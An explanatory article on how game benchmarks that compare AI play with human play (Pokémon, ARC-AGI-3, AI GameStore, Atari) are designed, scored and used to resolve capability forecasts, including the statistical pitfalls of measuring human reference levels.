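# Human-referenced game benchmarks for forecasting AI capabilities and how they are scored

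## What a human-referenced game benchmark is

A human-referenced game benchmark is a test that compares how well an AI system plays a game with how well people play it. Forecasters use such tests to state their predictions about what AI systems will be able to do. For example, in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, estimated about an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI system would play Pokémon, or a video game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old.

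Each part of that forecast can be read in more than one way, so two people could agree on everything that happened in a run and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. Pokémon is a series of role-playing games in which the player explores a fictional country, catches creatures and trains them to fight. AI systems have finished several of the games, including Red, Blue and FireRed, which differ in how hard they are to see and navigate. The typical ten-year-old might be a child who has never played a Pokémon game, or one who finished another of them last year and has friends to ask. An AI system needs software to show it the screen and press the buttons, and that software can give it a little help or a lot. "As well as" could mean reaching the end, reaching it in the same number of hours, losing as few battles, or needing as little practice.

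### The basic terms

The *human reference level* is the measured or assumed human performance with which an AI system's play is compared. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured this level by recruiting 106 people to play short computer games and taking the median human score on each game. Cotra's ten-year-old is an assumed level, since the forecast gives no figure for how well such a child plays.

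A *human-normalised score* expresses the system's game score as a share of a human score on the same game. With the median person set to 100, as in AI GameStore, the calculation is

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{system's game score}}{\text{median human game score}}$$

If the median person earns 400 points and the system earns 100, its human-normalised score is 25.

The *harness* is the software between a model and a game. It gives the model observations, memory and tools, and passes the model's moves to the game. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a post by the blogger qingze, describes a simple harness of about 800 lines of code that connected FireRed to Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. On each turn the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. The harness behind Claude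 Plays Pokémon, a public livestream that David Hershey of Anthropic set up, gives more help by marking the tiles the character can walk on. Human players usually use a special move to light up a dark cave called Rock Tunnel, but a commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* pointed out that Claude didn't need the move because the markings showed the way. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own", and each such aid reduces how much of the game the benchmark tests.

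An *action* is one input that affects the state of the game, such as a key press. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines the word this way for its benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. A *step* is one turn of a harness, which may contain several button presses. In qingze's run, Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses per call, so 2,000 steps contained some 6,000 presses. The size of a step can also change within one project. Claude Opus 4.7, the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red on the livestream, could queue longer sequences of presses than earlier versions, and one commenter suspected that it used fewer steps than its predecessor but more presses. Step counts from two harnesses are therefore in different units, even for the same game.

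*First-run play* is play by a person or AI model that has not encountered the game before. A child who opens Pokémon Red for the first time is a first-run player, but no longer counts as one when starting again after losing a saved game. The distinction is harder to draw for an AI model because of *contamination*, meaning knowledge of a test that the model acquired from its training data. After the FireRed run, qingze read the logs of Fable 5's reasoning and found that the model had written down an errand (which city to visit, whom to talk to, what to collect) 141 turns before the game gave it the item in question. The model had been instructed not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon. Although it had no earlier experience of this run, it already knew the plot.

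A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. A pass-or-fail test can saturate early. In *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), AI models played Pokémon Blue up to the first gym badge, an early milestone. Three models earned the badge, in 160,021, 283,474 and 477,140 frames (a frame is one update of the game's picture). Pass-or-fail scoring would give all three the same mark, though the slowest took about three times as long as the fastest.

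*Resolution criteria* are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. Cotra's criteria include a deadline of 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026 and a rule for cases that are too expensive to test, which she will settle by the judgement of friends who know current AI systems well.

### Why forecasters use games

Success in a game is easy to see, such as when the player earns a badge or reaches the closing credits. Cotra's list for 2026 also contained a forecast about AI systems writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. When she reviewed the list in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she found the result of that forecast ambiguous. AI systems had produced real proofs, but several people doubted that the systems could explain them well enough to write the paper. There is rarely such doubt about whether a player has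 finished a video game. Games are also cheap to run and easy to repeat, as Fujinuma and colleagues note, and researchers can start every player from the same position.

People of all ages play games, so a researcher can recruit a comparison group without looking for specialists, and a reader who has never seen an AI benchmark has some idea of what it takes to finish a children's game. Ying, Truong and colleagues argue that a broad sample of human games should cover a broad range of human abilities, because the games people design for each other turn planning, navigation, memory and social judgement into small tasks. Their own sample is much narrower, as they acknowledge, and consists mainly of casual digital games that a person can pick up quickly.

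Some games are also attractive as benchmarks because they take a long time to play. Hershey told Engadget, in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted to see how Claude copes when it has to "work over a very long period of time". A role-playing game requires thousands of connected decisions, and an early mistake, such as walking past a key, can set the player back by days.

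The clear goals and quick feedback that make a task easy to judge also help the player. Cotra says she picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI systems.

Cotra includes games mainly because, as she writes in Planned Obsolescence, they are a good setting for measuring *in-context learning*, in which a model improves by using the material in front of it, without any change to its weights (the numerical parameters set by training). In a game, the harness repeatedly gives the model the current screen, recent events and its notes. The model tries something, the outcome is added to the record, and the model can use it in the next decision. Early in qingze's run, Fable 5 bumped into a ledge, moved along it until it found a gap, and noted that the character can cross ledges only downwards. The harness compressed the older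 history dozens of times, but the note survived, and the model did not struggle with ledges again. Cotra wants to know how much an agent without game-specific help can improve through this kind of experimentation over several hours.

The ledge and the errand come from the same run, but only the ledge shows learning during play. A new game is therefore better evidence of such learning than a famous one. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* for games whose rules the player has to discover, and which differ enough from established titles that players can't rely on old habits or online walkthroughs. They add that a game stops testing adaptation once people and AI systems have experience of it, so researchers need a continuing supply of new games. In a follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze used the same model and harness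 to play a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026.

Pokémon Red meets this standard poorly. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* lists two defects: the models know the walkthroughs, and trouble seeing pixelated graphics held them back as much as poor reasoning. Still, according to the same post, no better-designed alternative has attracted nearly as much interest. Pokémon's standing as a benchmark is partly due to nostalgia.

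### Finishing, playing well and learning fast

Reports about AI and games often confuse three questions: whether a system can finish the game, whether it plays as well as a person, and whether it learns as fast as a person. A system can succeed on one and fail on another.

A test of whether a model finishes a game needs no human reference level, but it does not measure how well the model played. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in 2025, taking 406.5 hours over two attempts according to Fujinuma and colleagues. A finishing test can also make a small difference between models look large. Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months because it could not identify the floor switches onto which it had to push boulders. Opus 4.7 could see the switches and completed the game in May 2026. The two models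 get opposite results on a finishing test, although *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes the gain in intelligence as less than a big leap.

Testing whether a system plays as well as a person requires a measure of play and a human result on that measure. Fujinuma and colleagues use speed. The human record for reaching the first badge in Pokémon Blue is about 40,435 frames, and the best model in their live-play test, Claude Opus 5, took roughly four times as long. Another measure might rank the same players differently. For example, someone who stops to train a team before every gym will lose fewer battles but take longer.

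Learning speed is measured by how much experience a player needs to reach a given standard. Ying, Collins and colleagues point to the systems that mastered Atari games, Go and StarCraft, which developers trained over millions or billions of interactions with one fixed environment. Some came to play better than any human, but they learned far more slowly than people, who generally learn simple new video games in minutes. To measure the difference, Ying, Collins and colleagues suggest giving every player the same small number of attempts, or counting the attempts a system needs to reach average human performance.

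The ARC Prize Foundation instead counts the actions a player takes the first time they play a game, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. The two are the same only when the game is new to the player. A model that had memorised a solution would need very few actions but learn nothing, which is why most ARC-AGI-3 games are private.

Cotra's forecast relates to all three questions. Its wording, "at least as well as", is about quality of play, while her interest in games is about learning. The public most readily sees evidence from completed runs, which most directly show whether an AI can finish a game.

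### Experts, typical players and newcomers

The choice of person matters as much as the choice of question. An expert reference is the best human play on record, or something close to it. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the shortest time, provide verified records that can serve as this reference. A benchmark based on them is slow to saturate because a record can always fall, and for most games nobody can prove that a given time is the fastest possible. Cotra uses a top player as the reference in her harder game forecast, about the card game Slay the Spire 2. Comparing a system with experts shows how far it falls short of the best human play, but gives little idea of whether it has passed the ordinary player, who may be far below the record.

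A typical player represents the middle of a population, so the result depends on which population is used. The volunteers in AI GameStore were adults with a mean age of almost 39, so their median cannot be assumed to hold for ten-year-olds. Some researchers have defined the typical player loosely. *PokeLLMon* (2024), which tested a language-model agent in Pokémon battles, used a single invited player with more than 15 years of experience with the games to represent average human ability. The agent won 28 of 50 battles (56%) against this person, a margin that two evenly matched players could easily produce by luck. Even a wider margin would only have shown how the agent compared with one experienced player.

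Newcomers are people playing a game for the first time, whatever their general ability. ARC-AGI-3 takes its human figures from members of the public who had never seen its games. Such players still have relevant knowledge and can reason about what to do. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), a study of 121 unfamiliar games, hypothesizes that novices reason in much the same way as expert players and strong game programs, but with far less computation, and that their choices are far from random. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, describes learners who apply prior knowledge, explore and revise their ideas. A child new to Pokémon already knows that doors lead somewhere and that a locked one probably has a key, while a model may also know which floor the key is on.

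A person can be both typical and inexperienced, but the two properties are separate. AI GameStore's volunteers came close to having both, since each played a given game only once, for 120 seconds. But the researchers had adapted the games from popular titles, so anyone who had played the original would have started with an advantage. Cotra's forecast uses a typical ten-year-old but leaves open how much experience the child has. A child playing for the first time would set quite a different standard for the same AI system than one playing for the third time.

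## Writing a forecast that can be judged

A well-written forecast lets someone who had no part in writing it decide from the evidence whether it came true. A forecast about games needs to specify whose play sets the standard, which game to use, and how much the system may know or practise beforehand. It also needs limits on cost and on help from the harness, a threshold for success, and a deadline. Five published forecasts each leave some of these points unspecified.

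Two of these forecasts come from Cotra's January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. She gave an 80% chance to each of five tasks, including the Pokémon one, that she expected AI systems to manage by the end of the year. The Slay the Spire 2 task is one of five that she thought AI systems would probably still fail. She also expected to be right about four of those, which implies a 20% chance of success for each.

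The blogger Scott Alexander posted a broader question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events and the market price serves as a probability. His market, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*, is about whether a system could match a human player without any practice. Traders put the chance at 47% in April 2026, down from 65% in January 2025.

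Anthony (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The system has to pass four tests, one of which is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores connected rooms. An early copy of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, gives the full criteria. The last of the five forecasts comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which asked machine learning researchers when AI systems would be able to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games.

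| Clause | Pokémon | Slay the Spire 2 (January text) | Random games in 2028 | Montezuma's Revenge | All Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Typical ten-year-old | Top player | "Amateur human" | Typical college-educated person | Professional game testers |
| Game | Pokémon or one of similar difficulty | This game, or a later one of similar complexity | A wide variety, chosen at random | This game only | "All Atari games" |
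| Prior exposure | No special fine-tuning | No guides in training, no fine-tuning | Not stated | Not stated | No game-specific knowledge |
| Practice | Not stated | "Some time to learn" | None | Under 100 hours of play | No limit stated |
| Harness | Generic, no more help than Claude Plays Pokémon | Generic | Programmers have days to connect it | Visual input and standard controls | Not stated |
| Budget | What a person would earn for the task | The same | Not stated | Not stated | What a leading laboratory could do in a year |
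| Success | At least as well | Comparable win rate | At least as well, over 50% of the time | All 24 rooms | Better than the testers |
| Date | End of 2026 | End of 2026 | 2028 | Forecasters supply it | Respondents supply it |
| Judge | Cotra, with friends' help | The same | Not stated | Question author and two experts, if disputed | Not stated |

### The person and the practice

The Montezuma's Revenge clause is the only one of the five that can be scored without information about how people play. A judge can watch the run, count the rooms and check the hours. Anthony wrote that a typical college-educated person could easily pass all four tests, but he gave no measurements for this one. If most graduates would give up long before the last room, a system could fail the clause and still play better than they do.

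The practice limit matters as much as the number of rooms. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) concerns the same game but allows less than half an hour of practice, which is less than 1/200 of the longer limit. A system that needs 80 hours would meet the longer limit but not the shorter one.

Alexander compares the system with an "amateur human" who has not practised the game either. One trader objected that the phrase fits both a random seven-year-old and an adult who has spent thousands of hours on similar games. Another wondered whether he meant "novice". The ban on practice leaves this unclear because it covers only the game being tested. Someone who has played a dozen other shooters will find a new one fairly easy.

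Alexander also requires the system to improve at a rate within about a factor of ten of the person's. Traders on an earlier copy of the Manifold page disagreed about how to measure time. One pointed out that the chess program AlphaZero caught up with Stockfish, a leading rival, in four hours, but played at least tens of thousands of games against itself in that time. A system that ran many copies of a game at once could therefore improve as much per hour as a person while needing far more play. One trader assumed that the question meant time spent in the game, and another guessed that it meant ordinary clock time, with parallel play forbidden.

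In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts handled this better by asking about standard of play and speed of learning in separate tasks. Besides the task with professional testers, it asked when a system could outperform human novices on half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Another task was to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes, with training on other games allowed. AI Impacts told respondents that the best-known Atari system of the time already beat professional testers on 47% of games, but had used hundreds of hours of play to learn them. That system was close to the required standard of play but learned far too slowly.

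### The game, the harness and the budget

Cotra's wording, "a similarly difficult video game", allows evidence from games other than Pokémon, but someone has to decide which games are similar. Choosing games at random avoids that decision only if there is a list to choose from. Alexander names shooters, strategy games and flight simulators as examples but gives no list. One trader asked whether half the games on the online store Steam would be enough, and guessed that about half of Steam's games were visual novels with hardly any gameplay, in which case a system could pass by clicking through stories.

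His harness clause limits only the programmers' time. Traders asked whether the harness could supply enemies' on-screen coordinates or include an aimbot, which aims the player's weapon automatically. In another copy of the Manifold discussion, one trader suggested that a language model could write its own bot for a shooter, and another doubted that the ban on practice would allow this.

A run from September 2026 shows why a time limit is not enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, the developer Andrew Boyd got Jev, a model that can only choose from a list of options, to the end of Pokémon Red in about a week. Jev did not read the screen. Claude Opus 5 followed the game log and rewrote the options when Jev got stuck, and tips from viewers also went into the list. The harness changelog had 474 entries, most of them pairing a failure with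 a repair. The run took days rather than months, but Cotra's clause would exclude it because the harness was specific to the game and gave far more help than the one behind Claude Plays Pokémon. However, she does not specify which version of the Claude Plays Pokémon harness she means, and its limit on queued button presses changed between models.

Cotra writes in a footnote that a precise forecast would need to specify a maximum budget for running the model, but she doubts that the exact figure usually matters. She thinks a system will typically either fail at any realistic budget or succeed for much less than a person would cost. For ambiguous cases, she imagines a budget comparable to the cost of paying a human to do the same task.

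This rule suits her forecast about organising a birthday party, because people do that job for money. Nobody pays a ten-year-old to finish Pokémon, so a judge would have to choose a wage and a number of hours. The price of the AI system's run may also be unclear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports a run through the puzzle game Portal that would have cost $571.18 at the rates OpenAI charges developers, but the person who ran it paid through a $200 subscription. If a human player would need 15 hours at $20 an hour, the budget would be $300, and the run would be within it at the subscription price but over it at the developer rates.

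### Dates and judges

The format of a question about timing changes the forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey answered by 352 researchers. Some gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others gave its probability after fixed numbers of years. Both formats give points on the same probability curve, but respondents consistently predicted later arrival when the survey fixed the years. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median forecast was a 50% chance within 40 years in the first format and 30% in the second.

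Forecasters also differ over who should decide whether a prediction came true. If a claim to have met the Metaculus criteria is disputed, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* describes a rule for a set of other people's predictions. The forecasters' own assessment stands, and if they publish none, the person running the markets gives a language model the exact wording to judge. Cotra relies on her friends' judgement, which leaves the most discretion. This always produces an answer, but an outsider can't reconstruct how the friends reached it.

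### What "all Atari games" meant

In March 2020 DeepMind published Agent57, a system that beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual benchmark. Katja Grace, who had run the 2016 survey with John Salvatier and others, then had to work out whether this fulfilled the survey's Atari task. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) examines the human comparison, the ban on game-specific knowledge, the range of games, and whether the result had any other problems.

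She accepted the human comparison because the baseline for at least 49 of the games came from professional testing under controlled conditions, and she assumed that the others met a similar standard. The testers had practised each game for about two hours, and she quickly found higher scores online for a few games. They were probably not top players, but the survey question was only about professional testers. She was less certain about game-specific knowledge, a term she found somewhat ambiguous. Agent57 seemed to have none under any likely interpretation, though she added that she did not know much about the technical details.

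"All Atari games" was harder, because there are hundreds of games for the Atari 2600 alone and Atari made other consoles. Grace first considered what the respondents had probably meant. If the 57 games were a longstanding benchmark, machine learning researchers would likely have meant only those, or at most the games for the 2600.

Grace then took the wording more literally and asked whether success on 57 games implied that a system could learn the rest. It helped that the researchers who assembled most of the benchmark had chosen its games partly by chance. They started from 381 titles on a Wikipedia list, narrowed these to 123 that had their own page, had a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither adult-themed nor prototypes, and then drew 50 at random. Grace saw no reason why the filters should favour easy games. She considered that eight years of work on these games might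 have produced methods that suited them and would fail on others, but thought it unlikely that closing such a gap would take more than another year.

The extra year was acceptable because the survey counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, do it in less than a year. DeepMind therefore did not have to play the remaining games. Her argument from random selection is the stronger of the two because it relies on facts about the benchmark rather than a guess about what respondents were thinking, though it still requires an inference from the 123 eligible games to the full list.

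Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, and suggested waiting a few weeks in case someone found a fault. The median respondent had given a 10% chance of this by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026, though only 19 people had answered the version with the 2021 date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a later survey paper, also counts the milestone as met by Agent57, but it combines the 2016 answers differently and puts their 50% date at late 2033. The respondents were about six years too cautious by the first method and more than thirteen by the second. They were not too cautious across the whole survey, since their answers implied that about four milestones would be met by the start of 2022 and only two were.

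The wording of the other milestone, poker, caused similar trouble. The survey had asked about playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2019 an AI system beat elite professionals at Texas hold'em, but a forum version of *Atari early* notes that the World Series includes several kinds of poker and leaves the outcome open. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts the milestone as achieved.

### How wording drifts

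Grace was working from a fixed text, but the wording of Cotra's forecast about Slay the Spire 2 changed between January and August 2026, when she reviewed her predictions on Planned Obsolescence. The January version compares the AI system with "a top player" and gives it "some time to learn the game just as the human would". The August version specifies a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours" and gives the system a comparable amount of time to learn and practise.

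The new wording is easier to test because it specifies an amount of practice. It also lowers the standard, since the best players can spend hundreds of hours on a game within months of its release. It is also ambiguous, because the player could be an expert in such games who has spent 50 hours on this one, or the best of everyone who has played for 50 hours. In August Cotra judged that AI systems were still well below even the 50-hour level, so the change had not affected the outcome. If a system reached that level by December but still lost to more experienced players, the forecast would be right under one wording and wrong under the other. In that case the January wording should be used, because she registered it in advance.

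She kept the wording of her Pokémon forecast but changed how she assessed it. In the January footnote, she measured a fair budget by human pay. In August, she suggested that the fairest comparison is how much computation the person and the AI system each need to reach the same performance. She also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, and decided the result herself when they disagreed. In the August post, she calls a forecast "falsified" when AI systems have achieved the task, so for the Pokémon task, which she had expected them to achieve, "falsified" means that her prediction was right.

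A forecast can change when someone else adapts it. In a dialogue, Cotra imagined an AI system that could "get decent" at an unfamiliar type of game after about an hour. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* changed this to "human level performance" after an hour. Three people who know the game would decide unclear cases by majority vote. After people had already placed bets, a trader asked about a system that could play the strategy game Civilization but got stuck on StarCraft. The question's creator replied that one new type of game was enough, which made a positive result much easier to reach.

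### The ten-year-old forecast, rewritten

An organiser could turn Cotra's Pokémon forecast into a test with terms like these, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

> By 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026, an AI model that was on public sale by 1 December will earn at least as many badges in 20 hours of play as the median child in a group of 40 ten-year-olds, in at least three of five runs. The game is a fan-made Pokémon game with eight badges, published after the model's training data ends, and the organiser names it before testing begins. Each child has played another Pokémon game but not this one, and plays it once, alone and without a guide. The model has no web access, and its developer states in writing when the training data ends and that it did not fine-tune the model on Pokémon. The harness supplies screenshots and the model's own notes, and passes on button presses.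 The organiser publishes the harness code before the first run, and nobody changes it afterwards. The 20 hours exclude time when the game is paused for the model to think. The budget is $400 per run at the developer's list prices, equal to 20 hours' pay at $20 an hour. Two named referees with no ties to an AI developer check the recordings and logs, and a third settles any disagreement. If nobody completes the test by the deadline, the forecast is void.

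Cotra's 80% does not carry over to this version, which is a different and in several ways stricter claim.

Testing the children is the largest expense. Forty children playing for 20 hours each would need 800 hours of supervision, which comes to $16,000 if each family receives $20 an hour, before the cost of staff. The five AI runs could cost at most $2,000 in total. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides a precedent for measuring people on this scale, with a baseline from about 500 members of the public. That baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed each level, so it leaves out those who failed. Counting badges after a fixed time keeps every child in the result, but it doesn't test whether the system can finish the game. A model could pass and then get stuck near the end, as Opus 4.6 did in Victory Road.

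Choosing children who already know the series makes the comparison fairer, because any current model will have been trained on text about Pokémon. However, these children represent only ten-year-olds who play Pokémon. The fan-made game removes the walkthroughs at little expense, but it may be easier or harder than an official one, and a result on it would interest fewer people than one on Pokémon Red. The organiser also has to trust the developer's statement about the training data.

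The plain harness would rule out a run like Jev's. This harness gives less help than Cotra allowed, so a model might fail because it misreads the graphics, even if it plans as well as a child. Pausing the clock while the model thinks favours the model, since a child's hesitation uses up playing time, but without the pause a slow connection could decide the result.

At list prices, the $400 limit would exclude a run as expensive as the one through Portal, even if the same run became affordable a few months later. Requiring three successes out of five guards against a lucky run but costs five times as much as a single attempt. The sale date excludes any model released in December. Under the void clause, the forecast ends without an answer if nobody pays for the test, whereas Cotra's friends would have given one.

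## Measuring how well people play

To compare an AI system with the median ten-year-old, an organiser first has to measure how well the median ten-year-old plays. The organiser has to choose which population to study, how to recruit from it, what to tell the players, how much to pay them, how long to let them play, what to record, and which statistic should stand for "human". Each choice can raise or lower the human reference level without anyone playing better or worse. The studies behind ARC-AGI-3 and AI GameStore made most of these choices differently.

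### Choosing the players

The widest possible population is everyone alive. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls this an ideal target but lists problems with it. Patterns of behaviour in India and China could dominate the result, and a sample of all ages and states of health would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. An AI system might match that group more easily than healthy, educated adults. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They reason that real-world situations call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, often through formal education.

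That group excludes ten-year-olds, so a baseline that followed this advice could not settle Cotra's forecast. *From Human-Level AI Tales* plays down the choice of population, comparing it to choosing the metre or the degree Celsius. The human data only fix the scale, and researchers can then place any group of people or any AI system on it. This works for a scale with many marks, but a forecast has only one threshold, and moving it from ten-year-olds to educated adults can change whether the forecast counts as correct.

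*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in person in San Francisco. They varied in age, education, income and occupation, but ARC Prize did not try to match the sample to any particular population. Everyone in it could get to a testing centre in the city and had 90 minutes free. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives a slightly different total of 486 participants, who between them tried 414 candidate games.

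Ying and colleagues recruited 106 adults for AI GameStore (58 men, 46 women and two non-binary participants) through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Online recruitment reaches people who live far from a laboratory, but it also selects for people used to doing tasks on a computer, which probably helps in a keyboard game.

### Running the sessions

ARC Prize told its participants which actions were available in each game, but did not tell them that the study was related to AI. Each person had one attempt at a game and could restart the current level, but could not go back to a level they had completed. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. In a 90-minute session, people got through about nine games on average.

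Participants received between $115 and $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. The bonus encouraged them to try hard, but also to leave difficult games for easier ones. A few rushed through the games, abandoning the hard ones to attempt as many easy ones as possible. ARC Prize excluded their sessions because it thought they had misunderstood the incentive, though they may have understood it correctly. Excluding them makes the remaining group more persistent than the public as a whole.

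The rules for recording have a similar effect. A session counted as an attempt only if it contained more than 30 actions, so a person who gave up after 20 does not appear in the data as a failure. The 2,893 attempts took 427.9 hours in total. The median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes and the median unsuccessful one 5.9 minutes, far short of the 20-minute prompt. The results therefore measure persistence as well as the ability to learn, since most people who failed stopped before running out of time on that game. They may have been stuck or bored, or the next game may have offered a better chance of $5.

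In the AI GameStore study, the researchers assigned each participant ten games at random, so no one could improve their results by choosing easier games. Each person played each game once, for 120 seconds, while the software recorded the full play and logged the score every half second. Afterwards, participants rated the games an average of 52 out of 100 for fun and 59 for difficulty. These ratings are a useful check because people who find a game tedious may not play it as well as they can.

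The time limit largely determines what such a study measures. After two minutes, a player has learned the controls and perhaps the main idea of the game, so someone who learns slowly but would be excellent after an hour gets a low score. A two-minute limit is reasonable for measuring how beginners play casual games, but it would not work for Pokémon, where two minutes is barely enough to leave the first house.

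### What it means that humans solve every game

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark's games, meaning that at least two people out of a panel of about ten solved each game. This doesn't show that a typical person can solve all, or even most, of the games.

ARC Prize has published the results for its 25 public games. Participants played them 342 times and completed every level in 145 of those plays, so the success rate was

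$$\frac{145}{342} \approx 42\%$$

The success rate is 42%, so someone who tried nine games would expect to finish about four. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the plays but only 15 of the solves, and without it the rate is 45%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players reached the end, so the median player failed.

The following five games show how much the results vary. The last column gives the median number of levels completed, including players who gave up.

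| Game | Plays | Full solves | Share who solved it | Levels completed by the median player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| lf52 | 11 | 4 | 36% | 9 of 10 |
| su15 | 13 | 3 | 23% | 3 of 9 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 2 of 6 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% | 7 of 9 |

The share of full solves gives no credit for partial progress, so the 42% makes people look worse than a measure that did. Bp35 has the lowest share of full solves of the five games, but its median player completed seven of the nine levels, whereas most players of su15 did not get past the fourth. In lf52, four people completed every level except the last. However, these are public games, and ARC Prize designed the private games it uses to score AI systems to be significantly harder for both people and AI.

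The 100% figure is the share of games that at least one person on the panel solved. It is partly a result of how ARC Prize built the benchmark. A game that fewer than two people solved went back to its developer for revision, and only games that passed could enter the final set of 135. The figure would therefore be 100% even if most people found most of the games too hard.

A panel of ten is also quite likely to pass a game that few people can solve. If each person has probability *p* of solving a game, independently of the others, the probability that at least two out of ten succeed is

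$$1-(1-p)^{10}-10p(1-p)^{9}$$

A game has a 62% chance of passing if one person in five can solve it, and still has a 26% chance if only one in ten can. A developer who revises a rejected game gets another attempt.

Coverage is still useful because it shows that a person with no special training can finish each game, so a broken game does not explain an AI system's failure. ARC Prize also acknowledges that its panel is small and uncontrolled. But coverage can mislead when it is compared with an AI system's score. The abstract of *ARC-AGI-3* contrasts the 100% with scores below 1% for the leading AI systems of March 2026. The 100% pools the successes of hundreds of people, while each AI score is one system's average efficiency. Calculating coverage for AI systems in the same way would mean giving every game to ten different systems and counting it as solved if any two of them finished.

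### Counting only those who finish

ARC-AGI-3's human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even. (An earlier version used the second-best player.)

Leaving out everyone who failed produces *completer bias*, in which a statistic describes a more able or more persistent group than the one that started the task. In su15, only three of the 13 players got beyond level 4, so the human baseline for levels 5 to 9 comes from those three. On the last level, the baseline is the second-best of their three results, which ranks second out of 13 if the ten players who never got there count as slower. A system that needed slightly more actions than that would score a little worse than the human baseline, even though it did better than ten of the 13 people.

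The group also changes during the game. Nearly everyone completes the first level, so the baseline there is close to an ordinary participant's performance. By the end, the baseline may reflect only the best fifth of participants. A system that played every level as well as the median person who started the game would therefore appear to get worse as the game went on.

Players who quit before finishing are hard to include in the results. Recording the time or number of actions they had used when they quit would be wrong, because a person who gave up after five minutes would then look faster than one who solved the game in eight. One solution is to treat each unfinished attempt as a lower limit, so that a player who quit after 150 actions is recorded as needing more than 150. If over half of the players did not finish, the median is only "more than anyone observed", and it is more honest to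 report the share who finished alongside the typical number of actions among those who did.

AI GameStore avoids the problem because everyone has a score after 120 seconds, including a player who has achieved almost nothing.

The bias also occurs outside games. *Think Fast* (2026), which rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, timed people on various problems. Participants made 733 attempts, but the time estimates used only the 495 correct ones. If the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, the tasks take a typical participant longer than the published times suggest.

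### What a panel of ten can show

Even an unbiased median is uncertain when it comes from only a few people. Half of ARC Prize's public games had five or fewer players who reached the end. Suppose five people finish a level in 40, 55, 70, 110 and 190 actions. The median baseline is 70, but another five people could have produced a different one.

Each finisher has an even chance of being above or below the true median of all the people who could finish. The range from the fastest to the slowest misses that median only if all five happen to be on the same side of it. The probability that the range contains it is therefore

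$$1-2\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{5}=93.75\%$$

In the example, the five results give about 94% confidence that the true median is between 40 and 190 actions. The narrower range from 55 to 110 has only a 62.5% chance of containing it. An AI system that used 90 actions could be better or worse than the typical finisher, and we can't tell which from these data. With two finishers, as on the last levels of bp35 and sp80, even the full range has only a 50% chance of containing the true median.

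AI GameStore based each median on slightly more people. Its 106 participants each played ten of the 100 games, an average of 10.6 plays per game. A study can have hundreds of participants and still compare the AI system with only about ten people on each game.

Averaging over many games reduces this noise, because a baseline that is too high in one game tends to offset one that is too low in another. It does not reduce completer bias, which shifts baselines in the same direction in every game that some people fail to finish. Testing more people would not remove this bias either. If only 30% of players can finish a level, testing 1,000 players instead of ten measures the median finisher more precisely, but that finisher is still unrepresentative of players as a whole.

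The median player in both studies is a composite. Nobody played all the games, and a person who scores in the middle on one game may score near the bottom on another. A real person of average ability would score below this composite on roughly half the games.

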